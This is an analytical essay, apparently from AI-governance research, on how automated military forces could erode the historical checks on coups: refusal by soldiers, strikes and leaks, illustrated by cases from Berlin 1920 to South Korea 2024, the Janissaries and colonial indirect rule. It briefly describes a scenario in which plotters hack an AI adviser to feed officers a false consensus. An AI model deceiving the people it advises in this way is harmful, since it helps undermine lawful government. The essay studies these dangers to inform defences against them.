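The logic of coordination can work for or against plotters. In the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, Orbach reports, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble and losing their troops. The plotters came to believe that their soldiers would not obey, and called off the attack on the parliament. When junior officers seized much of central Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win, until the emperor openly ordered the army to put the revolt down and every officer knew what all the others would do.

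Some of this would work less well against machines. Yeltsin won partly by making the plotters doubt their own soldiers, and in Tokyo the rebels' soldiers eventually deserted. Machines loyal to one person will not desert when they hear on the radio that he is losing. AI might also help with the bluff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. But a false consensus is hard to maintain if people have other ways to communicate. The Turkish plotters of 2016 captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

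Creating the automated force might itself give resisters their signal to act together. A robot army needs budgets, contracts and rules about who commands it, and much of this would be visible in a country with a working legislature and press. If a president put the new units under his own office and removed the requirement for a second approval, his potential opponents would all see it at the same time and know that the others had seen it. They could unite against it even if they disagreed about everything else. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest, but he has in mind a rogue AI, which would have to steal the legal authority that a president already holds.

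But most purchases are ambiguous. If opponents see the force before it works, they have a reason to act together, but once it works, seeing it persuades each of them that the others will give up. A plotter could avoid the early alarm by keeping the machines' loyalty secret, though he then could not intimidate anyone until he used them.

Delay also hurts the opponents. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who will join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived one attempt, they all know that it is fairly strong, and they may never move against it again, however dissatisfied they become. A failed attempt to stop the president's robot program could likewise leave officers less willing to try again, even if most of the army were still human.

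## Historical cases of soldiers and officials asked to support a seizure

About half of recorded coup attempts succeed. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the chief executive, and counts the attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

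These figures leave out many of the refusals that matter most. Powell and Thyne exclude plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots. If a colonel approaches six fellow officers about a coup and drops the idea when all six decline, they don't count it. Attempts that go ahead are presumably those whose leaders thought they had enough support.

The figures also leave out executive coups, in which a leader already in office seizes extra powers. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases, and the same rule would exclude South Korea in 2024. The list is also still changing. On their data page, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and said substantial revisions would follow.

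Singh tested his theory that officers back the expected winner using data that, according to Australian Outlook, include all known military coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Powell and Thyne warn that counting only military attempts tends to leave out failures. In Senegal in 1962, for example, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup and failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military. Attempts by senior officers succeed much more often than those by middle and lower ranks. This fits Singh's theory, because other officers expect a general to win, but generals also command more troops and may be better at judging when a government is weak.

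### When forces defect from a government

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, so they didn't count individual desertions or civil servants who stopped working.

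In an analysis of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success, meaning the ratio of success to failure, by about 46. Defections would therefore raise a 30% chance of success to about 95%. In violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

The main weakness is reverse causation. Soldiers may desert a government because it is already failing, and Singh's interviews suggest that many do. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, without recording whether it came before or after the regime began to collapse, and they acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. They also worry that their list over-represents successful campaigns, because those that a regime crushed early left fewer records.

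Even apart from causation, the study supports the argument for the window less than the figure of 46 suggests. Defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Nonviolent methods also didn't make defections significantly more likely, so protesters can't count on winning soldiers over by staying peaceful.

Individual cases can show whether refusals came before a seizure failed, but not how often people refuse, because the best-known cases are famous for how they ended. They also show how much refusals differ. Someone who receives an unlawful order can refuse it openly, delay it or carry it out badly, leak it to people who can oppose it, or stand aside and let others decide the result.

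### Berlin, Algiers and Moscow

In March 1920 a brigade of about 5,000 men marched into Berlin to overthrow the elected government, which had ordered the brigade to disband. Most of the army's leading generals were unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers. The government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

The army had stood aside and let Kapp take the capital, but he couldn't govern it. Senior officials refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down Berlin's transport and utilities. He gave up after four days. The strike and the officials' refusals began while his troops still held the city, so they can't be explained simply as people deserting a losing side. Historians can still disagree about how much the strike added to the officials' refusal, and Kapp also lacked firm army support outside Berlin.

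These refusals depended on who gave the orders and who the targets were. The army that refused to fight Kapp's men fought armed workers in the Ruhr a few weeks later.

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers with elite paratroopers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Most of the French soldiers there were conscripts, who did not want to prolong the war. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey the plotters, and conscripts heard it on transistor radios. Many then stayed in their barracks, withheld transport or ignored officers who had joined the revolt, which collapsed within days.

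Like the conscripts, many career officers held back. But the paratroopers who took the city obeyed the plotters, and the refusals came mainly from the larger force the generals needed to keep control of Algeria. Conscripts drove trucks, guarded depots and ran radios, so a ruler who automated such routine work would have less to fear from them.

In Moscow in August 1991, the refusals that mattered came from far fewer people. Orbach describes how Yeltsin's side made the plotters doubt their troops, but he doesn't settle what the troops did. The plotters wanted special units, above all the KGB's Alpha Group, to storm the Russian parliament. Alpha's officers saw the crowds outside, expected heavy casualties and, by their later accounts, would not attack. Other commanders also held back.

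Open refusal is hard to distinguish from delay here, because accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order, and after the coup failed, every officer had a reason to remember himself as brave. The plotters had plenty of soldiers in Moscow but few who could take a defended building quickly, so a few hundred specialists had leverage that thousands of ordinary soldiers lacked.

### South Korea in December 2024

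On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to make him lift it. Unlike the plotters in Berlin or Algiers, he was already the lawful commander, so his subordinates could tell themselves they were following orders.

Many of the soldiers and officials asked to support President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024 did so. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Its ruling, published in English as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, found that soldiers broke windows to enter the main Assembly building and that police blocked the grounds, so some lawmakers had to climb over a wall. Yoon had told the special warfare commander and others to break down the doors and drag people out. JURIST's *South Korea court sentences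 former minister to prison* reports that the interior minister relayed orders to cut off electricity and water to media outlets critical of Yoon.

But important parts of the operation were slow. Helicopters carrying troops needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. According to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, he refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flights. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40 p.m., more than an hour after the declaration. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.

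Soldiers also went to the National Election Commission, where they took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. They did not remove the servers, and a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024) credited this to passive resistance by members of the unit. One counterintelligence officer turned back at a highway rest stop. In another unit, a department head withdrew all his people from a joint task force without telling their commander, but only after the Assembly had voted to end martial law.

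The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. In this case the refusals clearly came before the attempt failed. Kim first refused the helicopters 19 minutes after the declaration, when the outcome was still unknown.

But it is less clear whether soldiers would have resisted a more violent order. When a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, it noted that he did not seem to have planned carefully and had tried to limit the use of force (Han Su-hyun, 2026, *12·3 Martial Law, Two Years On*). Yoon denies ordering any violence against lawmakers or citizens, and a ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027.

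In September 2026, a court sentenced five senior commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison. *All "Martial Law Army" Commanders Get Prison Terms* (Choi Ki-chul, 2026) reports that the judges acknowledged one commander had told his troops to go unarmed, but credited the absence of direct violence to passive field officers and soldiers and to citizens' resistance. The judges also found that the army chief had forbidden special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. Even people who joined the operation therefore limited what it could do.

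The trials have also shown that partial compliance can be risky. An officer who delays, hoping to be safe whichever side wins, may instead give both sides a reason to punish him. The defence ministry decorated Cho in 2025 for not carrying out unlawful orders, according to an announcement reproduced in *Posting this for no particular reason…*. In August 2026, however, special prosecutors charged him over the deployment of troops to the Assembly. They say his conduct cannot count as a refusal, Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports.

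Prosecutors have had a harder time with officials who provided procedural cover. A court sentenced Prime Minister Han Duck-soo to 23 years, finding that he had called a cabinet meeting with just enough ministers to make the declaration formally valid, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026). An appeals court cut this to 15 years and acquitted him of failing to restrain the president. Han Su-hyun reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court also rejected Han Duck-soo's conviction for giving the appearance of a proper cabinet meeting, and sent the case back. The court required strict proof that he meant to subvert the constitution at the time of each act.

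The declaration lacked the legally required signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers. Soldiers moved that night without checking for them, and four months later the Constitutional Court treated the omission as a violation. A signature requirement protects people only if some person or machine refuses to act when the signatures are missing.

Some officials also disclosed information about the plot, but only after martial law was over, too late to help stop the seizure. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, said he had declined to help find politicians whom the plotters wanted to arrest, and he told lawmakers about the request three days after the declaration. Kwak Jong-keun, the special warfare commander, gave investigators an early written statement and testified against Yoon, though he was himself sentenced to nine years in prison. These disclosures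 helped to remove and convict Yoon.

The Assembly's vote would have had little effect if soldiers had ignored it. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a South Korean president ignored such a vote in 1952. By June 2026, according to Hwang's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026), the defence ministry was considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and, in some cases, refuse them.

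### Ghana after a successful coup

People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup has succeeded. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back. This fits the regime of Colonel Ignatius Acheampong, who seized power in 1972. The economy deteriorated badly under his rule, and in 1977 doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike to demand civilian government.

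Acheampong promised a transition but tried to keep a role for the military. In 1978 he held a referendum on a system in which soldiers, police and civilians would govern together without political parties. The electoral commissioner went into hiding after soldiers interfered with the count, and the government announced a narrow victory anyway. In July, just over three months after the vote, fellow officers forced Acheampong out. The military handed power to an elected president in September 1979, after another coup.

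People who had not stopped the seizure later made the country harder to govern by striking, but this took years, and it was other officers who finally overthrew the regime. Economic failure probably explains much of the dissatisfaction, so the strikes may have resulted from the regime's trouble as much as they caused its end. An autocrat whose machines could run hospitals, courts and ports would have less reason to fear such strikes, but that would take far more automation than seizing a capital.

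### Orders that someone else carried out

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded China's 38th Group Army, an elite force based near Beijing. On 18 May 1989 his superiors summoned him from a hospital and told him to send 15,000 soldiers with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital to enforce martial law against the protesters in Tiananmen Square.

Xu said that the protests needed a political solution and that soldiers couldn't separate good people from bad in a crowd. According to the court-martial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he also warned that anyone who carried out such a task might become "a sinner of history". He told his superiors that they had appointed him and could also dismiss him.

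But he did not try to stop his army. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to its political commissar and told him that others would have to decide who would command. At his trial he said that the unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling to take part. His lawyer argued that this was merely "passive non-execution", unlike obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion.

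The general was on trial before a military court, so he had good reason to play down his resistance. His prosecutors played it up, but they agreed that he had passed on the order and objected only that he had done so under duress. Two historians of the protests told The New York Times that they saw no reason to doubt the leaked video of the trial (*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*).

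Xu's refusal removed one general from a planned initial force of 50,000 soldiers. News of it spread, and prosecutors complained about foreign press reports and about leaflets in the square that called him a hero. But his refusal didn't lead to enough others to stop the operation. Residents blocked the first columns, and the leadership brought in more troops. On the night of 3 June, soldiers advancing into the city fired on civilians, and Xu's army took part under other commanders. Xu received five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*.

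Xu's refusal is the clearest example of open refusal achieving almost nothing, even though he commanded 15,000 of the soldiers. He refused to carry out his part of the order but left the chain of command intact. The leadership also had two weeks to work around him, whereas the South Korean plotters had only a few hours before the Assembly voted.

In January 2026, Iranian security forces fired on crowds and killed thousands of people after protests over a collapsing currency had turned into demands for an end to the regime. The government acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups gave much higher figures. No large unit is known to have changed sides, and the crackdown cleared the streets. During the crackdown, the government cut off the internet, which made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for soldiers to learn whether others were refusing orders.

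Iran's case shows that enough enforcers may still be willing to kill on a very large scale, and an autocrat who could recruit such people would not need to wait for robots. But Iran's rulers were defending power they already held, so the case doesn't show what the same forces would do for a newcomer.

Obedient security forces do not always save a government. In Nepal in September 2025, police killed 19 people on the first day of youth protests. The killings enraged the public, and the prime minister resigned the next day. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines could also lose power by killing protesters if he still needed ministers, merchants or foreign lenders, although their support would matter less if he could control the streets indefinitely.

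### Refusing with a smaller staff

None of these rulers could replace people with machines, so the cases can only suggest which kinds of refusal would still work if machines did most of the jobs. Refusals that depend on large numbers of people look weakest. The Berlin strikers and the conscripts in Algeria were effective because nobody could replace so many people at once. If machines drove the trucks and ran the power stations, the people who used to do those jobs would lose that leverage, even if they all opposed the ruler.

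Standing aside would work little better, because it hurts a ruler only when he needs active help. Soldiers who stood aside in Berlin made it easier for Kapp to take the city. The few people left in an automated army could still hinder a ruler by doing nothing if the machines needed them for repairs, fuel or authorisation.

People in a few positions could still delay a seizure that relied on an automated force. Kim Moon-sang held up the helicopters by himself because they needed his permission. Someone whose approval the automated force required could do the same, provided the commander couldn't override the requirement. But most of the delay in Seoul came from many people, and their superiors couldn't easily tell caution from disobedience. If only five people remained, a commander could see who was causing the delay and would have five people to threaten instead of thousands.

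An open refusal would be more likely to work if the ruler could not quickly replace the person refusing. The Chinese leadership could replace Xu because it had other generals and plenty of time. Alpha's officers were much harder to replace in one night. A small technical staff might be just as hard to replace if nobody else understood the system, but a ruler can screen a small staff for loyalty far more carefully than he can screen an army. He could also keep a second team in reserve.

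Leaking needs only one person, so in principle a smaller staff weakens it less than other forms of resistance. An engineer who found that a military system would obey the president even against the law could warn a legislature without having to disable anything. The cases offer little direct evidence that this would work, since the South Korean disclosures came after the danger had passed and the news about Xu changed little. A leaker would also be easier to identify on a small staff, and if the ruler kept the system's loyalty secret, there might be nobody who knew about it and could leak it.

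A warning would also have to reach people who could still act on it. Yoon announced martial law on television, so South Korea's lawmakers didn't need a leak to learn about it. Soldiers hesitated, and the lawmakers had just enough time to vote. If the force were automated, lawmakers might need the warning months earlier, while they still controlled its funding.

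## Historical cases of guards whose rulers replaced them

Ottoman sultans tried more than once to replace the Janissaries, their standing infantry. In 1807 the Janissaries helped depose a sultan who was building a new army, and in 1826 another sultan destroyed them.

### Selim III and the revolt of 1807

The Janissaries were once an elite force that lived in barracks, away from the rest of society. By the late eighteenth century many of them had trades in the city, people bought and sold Janissary pay tickets as an investment, and only a fraction of the corps went to war. When the government wanted 30,000 men from its salaried corps in 1791, the Janissaries replied that only 6,000 could go. But they were still dangerous in the capital. According to *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions*, the introduction to a history of the 1807 revolt, Istanbul had about 19 uprisings between 1622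 and 1826, and the sultan lost his throne in six of them.

After two damaging wars with Russia, Selim III began in the 1790s to build a European-style force called the New Order, with its own treasury. By 1806 it had 25,000 men on its rolls, split between Istanbul and the provinces. That summer he tried to station part of it in the Balkans, but local magnates and Janissary garrisons forced it to withdraw.

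The revolt began on 25 May 1807 among auxiliary troops in the forts along the Bosphorus. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* traces it to a rumour that the sultan would make them wear New Order uniforms. *Vaka-yi selimiyye or the Selimiyye incident*, a thesis on the revolt, finds that the government almost certainly never tried to do this, and that an attempt to put New Order soldiers in the forts triggered the revolt. In both accounts, the auxiliaries rebelled when they thought the new army was about to be imposed on them.

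They killed a commander and marched on the city, and Janissaries and civilians joined them. The deputy grand vizier and the empire's chief religious official sided with them. Selim abolished the New Order army and let the rebels kill eleven statesmen, but they deposed him anyway on 29 May. The New Order regiments in the capital stayed idle throughout.

The troops feared being replaced, but higher taxes, economic trouble and rivalry among statesmen had given many other people a reason to want Selim gone. The troops might not have succeeded without those people.

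### Mahmud II and the Janissaries

In 1808 a provincial magnate, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim. The reigning sultan had Selim killed first, so Alemdar put Selim's young cousin Mahmud II on the throne and became grand vizier. The two men started another new corps. In November the Janissaries heard that the government would soon abolish them and revolted again. The grand vizier died in the fighting. Mahmud held the palace with 4,000 to 5,000 men while his warships bombarded the city. He also had his deposed predecessor killed, which left the rebels no other man of the dynasty to put on the throne. After a few days the two sides agreed to a truce that let Mahmud keep his throne but required him to give up the new corps.

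Over the next 18 years he strengthened other parts of the army, especially the artillery, which had sided with the Janissaries in 1808. By 1826 it had about 10,000 gunners and another 4,400 men to move the guns, with better pay than before. He also removed capable Janissary officers and stayed on good terms with some of them. He often had to back down. In 1815 junior officers killed a commander whom he had told to discipline the corps, and in the early 1820s he had to let Janissary officers sit in the imperial council. Historians disagree about whether he planned from the start to destroy the corps, and archival research may never settle the question because he gave many sensitive orders only by word of mouth.

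In late May 1826, Mahmud II announced a new corps of drilled musketeers, but this time he drew its men from the Janissaries. Each of the 51 companies in the capital would supply 150 men, for a total of 8,109 including officers. They would receive regular pay and be promoted on merit. The agreement carried 209 signatures, about 140 of them from Janissary officers.

On the night of 14 June, soon after the drill began, other Janissaries attacked the houses of officials connected with the plan. Most of the officials had been warned and escaped. The next day the sultan sent in more than 10,000 men, by one chronicler's estimate, and called out armed civilians through their imams. His artillery set the barracks on fire at close range. The fighting took 41 minutes, according to one contemporary source. Thousands of Janissaries died in the fighting or in the executions that followed.

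| | 1807 | 1808 | 1826 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New troops | About 25,000 on the rolls | 4,000 to 5,000 fought for the sultan | Training had only just begun |
| Artillery | Joined the revolt | Joined the revolt | Fought for the sultan |
| Religious leaders | The most senior backed the revolt | Some lower-ranking ones joined it | The most senior backed the sultan |
| Adult rival for the throne | Yes | Yes, until the sultan had him killed | No |

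The sultan with the largest replacement force lost his throne, while Mahmud defeated the Janissaries with almost none. He needed only enough people who would fight them for one day, because he could build a full replacement army afterwards.

His new regiments were too few and too inexperienced for a major war, and he lost to Russia in 1828–29 and to the army of his own governor of Egypt in 1832. But in 1826 he had recently made peace with Iran, and Russia's new tsar did not want another war. A ruler who expects a few years without a foreign war can get rid of his old guards well before their replacements are ready. If the same holds for machines, soldiers could lose their power to refuse while robots are still much worse than humans at most of a soldier's work.

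The Janissaries saw in 1826 that Mahmud meant to replace them, and they revolted within days. But Mahmud had planned to benefit either way. Compliance would have given him a disciplined force drawn from their own ranks, and he already had a religious ruling and a signed agreement to justify crushing a revolt.

### The Streltsy, the Mamluks and the SA

The Streltsy were musketeers who had guarded Moscow since the sixteenth century. In 1682 they murdered relatives of Peter the Great, who was then a child, and he grew up to prefer regiments trained in the Western style. He kept the Streltsy on campaign and in distant garrisons, away from their homes and trades. In 1698, while Peter was travelling in western Europe, four Streltsy regiments marched from the western frontier towards Moscow. They complained of hardship and foreign officers, and some wanted to bring back Peter's half-sister Sophia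 as regent.

The rebel Streltsy had a fair idea that Peter meant to do without them, but they could not act together with the rest of the corps because he had scattered it. A government force under a Russian general and the Scottish officer Patrick Gordon met them outside Moscow and beat them with artillery in about an hour. Peter had needed loyal gunners, the new regiments and noble cavalry to put down the revolt. He hurried home and had more than a thousand of the rebels executed, but he still could not dispense with the Streltsy at once. After Sweden defeated him at Narva in 1700, he stopped disbanding them and used some of their regiments in the war.

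The Mamluks of Egypt were a military elite, originally made up of slave soldiers, who had dominated the country for centuries. They were more rivals than guards of its new governor, Mehmed Ali. They had fought him on and off for years and had good reason to distrust him, but many had come to terms with him by 1811. In March of that year he invited their leaders to a ceremony in the Cairo citadel. While they were riding in procession through a narrow passage between high walls, where they were in no position to fight, his Albanian soldiers shut the gates behind them and killed several hundred. Other troops hunted down Mamluks in the provinces.

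Very few people had to know the plan beforehand, but Mehmed Ali needed the Albanians to carry it out, and he soon had trouble with them too. When he tried to impose European drill on them in 1815, they mutinied and looted Cairo, and he dropped the idea. A few years later he began again at Aswan, hundreds of miles to the south, where the Albanians had little chance to interfere. He trained about 300 young mamluks of his own household as officers, then conscripted peasants to serve under them. By 1823 he had six regiments of about 3,200 men each.

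The SA, or Brownshirts, were the Nazi party's street fighters and had helped Hitler gain power. By 1934 they had around three million members, while treaty limits had kept the regular army to 100,000. Their leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted them to become the core of a new national army. This appalled the generals, whose support Hitler needed to fight the war he intended and to succeed the dying President Hindenburg.

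Röhm knew about the hostility but does not seem to have expected Hitler to kill him. He had agreed to send the whole SA on leave for July. On 30 June Hitler had the SA's leaders arrested, many of them at a lakeside hotel where he had called a meeting. The SS, a smaller party force still formally part of the SA, did most of the shooting, and the army supplied weapons and transport. At least 85 people died. The SA's three million men did nothing because they had no warning and had lost the commanders who could have called them out.

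### Guards who serve harder

Guards who fear for their future may also try to make themselves more useful. The best evidence comes from Argentina, where Intelligence Battalion 601 ran much of the kidnapping, torture and killing under the last military dictatorship.

Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, collected the records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 served in the battalion at some point between 1975 and 1983. The army promoted officers on merit and retired those it repeatedly passed over, so a poor result at the academy often ended a career early. Scharpf and Gläßel ranked each officer within his graduating class and tested whether a low rank predicted service in the battalion, controlling for factors such as his branch of the army, his age and the literacy rate of his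 home province.

An infantry officer with otherwise average characteristics had a 9% chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated bottom of his class and a 2.5% chance if he graduated top. Among the battalion's early recruits, the weaker graduates were also more likely to go to the department that carried out the abductions. Members of the battalion stayed in the army 16 months longer on average than similar officers elsewhere, and they retired at higher ranks.

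Even among officers at the bottom of their class, about nine in ten never joined the battalion. But a secret police needs far fewer people than a revolt, which requires many to act together. The battalion's 152 officers were under 4% of the pool, so it could fill its posts even if nearly everyone found the work repellent.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about replacement. First, officers could ask for a posting, but the general staff decided, so the records can't fully separate men who wanted the work from men the army chose for it. Second, these officers feared early retirement rather than a new force taking over from the whole army, so anyone who worked hard enough could still hope for a career.

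In a 2026 book that adds cases from Germany, the Soviet Union and The Gambia, Scharpf and Gläßel argue that the same career pressure can lead to a coup. *The Secret Police Playbook*, their summary of the argument, distinguishes "detouring", in which an officer takes on dirty work to revive his career, from "forcing", in which he helps to remove the leader who made him expendable. Which one he chooses depends largely on whether the regime is offering another way to advance. In a review of the book, Matthews adds from its findings that successful officers may also rebel if the regime systematically promotes their bloodier colleagues over them. He admires the Argentine data but doubts that the findings apply to the other countries, for which the book has no data as detailed.

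Scharpf and Gläßel also think a leader can create the pressure deliberately, by making jobs in the regular services insecure while a new unit hires generously. They see this in the expansion of the US immigration agency ICE alongside cuts elsewhere in the federal government, though they concede that nobody has published a systematic breakdown of who is joining ICE.

A programme to automate an army would put nearly every officer under this kind of pressure at once. If the ruler offered a few hundred posts supervising the machines, many officers would probably apply. In University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common?*, Scharpf proposes finding the people whose careers have stalled and offering them a favourable exit before a leader makes use of them. A legislature could fund generous pensions for officers in the same budget as the robots.

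### What made the difference

The Janissaries and their allies revolted over things they could see or hear about: soldiers arriving at a fort, a rumour of abolition, men drilling in a square. Mahmud's slow improvement of the artillery did more to defeat them but never provoked a comparable revolt. Soldiers today might likewise react strongly to a parade of armed robots but hardly at all to a contract for the robots' command software.

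Guards who saw the danger also needed the means to resist it. The rebels of 1807 were armed, close to the palace and used to acting together, and they had another prince to put on the throne. The Streltsy saw the danger but were scattered. The SA was enormous, but its leaders trusted Hitler, who was about to have them killed. These two forces were passive less because they were indifferent than because they were scattered or misplaced their trust, and a ruler can cause either.

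Threatened people are most likely to become more zealous when some of them can still save themselves individually. Mahmud used this incentive in 1826, when he offered Janissaries better careers in the corps meant to replace their own. Such an offer can split a force that might otherwise revolt as a whole. Because of the commitment problem, it works less well if everyone can see that machines will take the new posts too, so a ruler would want to be vague about when that will happen.

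These conditions rest on a handful of cases, all well known because they ended in bloodshed. Guards who retired peacefully on a pension left historians much less to write about, so the cases probably exaggerate how often replacement leads to violence. They are also weak evidence of how often an early revolt would succeed.

In every case the replacements were people, and some of them later turned on their rulers. Guards regiments that Peter had founded put his daughter Elizabeth on the Russian throne in a coup in 1741. German army officers tried to kill Hitler ten years after the army had helped him against the SA. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Last Century of Ottoman Istanbul* counts four of the seven sultans after Selim III as victims of military coups, and officers of the army that replaced the Janissaries helped to depose Sultan Abdülaziz in 1876. *Chasing Janissary Ghosts* (Sunar, 2022) also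 describes how Mahmud went on fearing a Janissary rising long after he had destroyed the corps. In 1833 his official newspaper reported that two dead Janissaries had come back as evil spirits to torment a Bulgarian town.

A ruler with reliably obedient machines would avoid most of this, and would not need to spend 18 years winning the loyalty of gunners.

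## Historical cases of small elites ruling through intermediaries

In 1937 Britain governed almost 20 million Nigerians with 353 administrators. By comparison, Mahmud II sent more than 10,000 men to take control of one city in 1826. Britain needed so few administrators because it used indirect rule, in which a small ruling group leaves most of the governing to intermediaries, local power-holders who govern or police a population for it in return for privileges. Indirect rule is the nearest precedent for very few people controlling millions, and an aspiring autocrat could copy it before machines could do much of the work.

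### How few rulers there were

India's senior administrators belonged to the Indian Civil Service, which never had more than 1,200 members, nearly all of them British until the twentieth century, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. The census of 1901 counted about 232 million people in the provinces that Britain governed itself, or more than 190,000 for each of these officials. Another 62 million lived in states whose Indian princes ran their own internal affairs but left defence and foreign policy to Britain. In January 1939, the Indian Political Service, which dealt with the princes, had only 104 regular posts, 92 of them held by Europeans, according to Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament.

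The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene called the administrators of colonial Africa the "thin white line". In *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, Richens (2009) estimated from staff lists and population records that barely 3,000 of them governed almost 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies in the late 1930s. His figures for 15 British territories add up to about 1,300 administrators for 49 million people, with one for every 10,000 Africans in Swaziland and one for every 60,000 in Sudan.

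These counts depend on who qualifies as an administrator. Kirk-Greene and others repeated a figure of 35,000 Africans per administrator in the Belgian Congo, which left out 412 European agents who also worked in the districts. Including them lowers the figure to about 15,000. For Nigeria in 1920, Kirk-Greene gave 331 administrators, but Richens could find only 265.

### How indirect rule worked

A conqueror starts by finding someone people already obey and leaving him in place. Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that the more centralised a subordinate territory already is, the more indirectly the dominant power tends to rule it. A conqueror who controls a king can use the king's treasury and courts, but a region of independent villages has nobody whose orders the rest will follow. Naseemullah and Staniland (2017) describe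 this as a logic of conserving institutions.

The African evidence is less clear. Among 14 former British colonies, those with less developed states before colonial rule tended to have a larger share of court cases handled by customary courts (a correlation of −0.40). Richens calls this counter-intuitive and points out that the measure doesn't distinguish chiefs whom people already obeyed from chiefs whom the British had created. Colonial officials ruled through both kinds, but a chief they had created was useful to them only if the community accepted him.

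The ruler pays the intermediary with office, land or a share of the taxes. The ruler may give up very little, because much of the payment is letting the intermediary keep what he already had.

The ruler also keeps the intermediaries apart. The Imperial Gazetteer of India (1909), an official handbook, calls one period of British policy towards the princes "subordinate isolation". In the Gold Coast (now Ghana), an official reported in 1930 that disturbances were invariably "faction fights". As Richens explains, Africans who wanted land or power competed with each other over chieftaincies and the meaning of custom, so much of the opposition never reached the colonial government.

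Finally, the ruler holds a reserve force that can defeat any one intermediary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 intermediaries command 1,000 armed men each and the ruler has a reserve of 3,500. If the larger force always wins, he can beat any three intermediaries, although all 20 together have almost six times as many men as he does. No intermediary will revolt without expecting at least three others to join, and each can earn a reward by helping to put a revolt down.

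Historians disagree about what most helped so few officials run the British Empire. The National Archives' article *UK Government* mentions both the local elites who did much of the daily governing and the implicit threat of military intervention. Kirk-Greene thought the administrators' confidence and competence mattered most. Richens sides with those who think African collaborators mattered more. His case looks stronger, because even a confident official could hardly have collected a tax without chiefs, clerks or interpreters.

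### The people whom the headcount leaves out

Members of the Indian Civil Service gave orders and relied on other people to guard the roads and make arrests. Terence Creagh Coen's account of the services that ran British India describes a very small number of officers with "a vast cadre" of assistants and clerks below them. The Imperial Gazetteer of India lists about 145,000 police in 1901 and roughly 700,000 village watchmen. Hansard (1908) records about 75,000 British officers and men in the army in India, alongside roughly 150,000 Indian soldiers.

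The table adds these groups one at a time and divides the 232 million people of British India by the running total.

| Group added | Number | Running total | Inhabitants per person counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian Civil Service | 1,200 | 1,200 | 193,000 |
| British soldiers | 75,000 | 76,200 | 3,000 |
| Indian soldiers | 150,000 | 226,200 | 1,000 |
| Police | 145,000 | 371,200 | 630 |
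| Village watchmen | 700,000 | 1,071,200 | 220 |

This count is rough because it mixes figures from 1901 to 1908 and because the army also protected the princely states. It leaves out clerks, tax collectors, village headmen and the princes' own forces, so the true total was higher. Even without them, there were almost 900 other people for each member of the civil service, and more than nine in ten of the people counted were Indian.

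About 1,200 people made most of the important decisions, but Britain also needed a million others to keep working, and they could have refused. It could have managed without any thousand of these workers, but it depended on the workforce as a whole.

### The Indian rebellion of 1857

In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian infantrymen, or sepoys, rebelled. The Company, a trading company with its own armies, then governed most of India for Britain. It had 311,038 Indian troops and 39,500 British ones, a ratio of nearly eight to one, according to the Imperial Gazetteer of India. The sepoys were paid enforcers rather than intermediaries with land and followers of their own. But Britain depended on them as it did on intermediaries, and they were better armed than most of the Indian princes' men.

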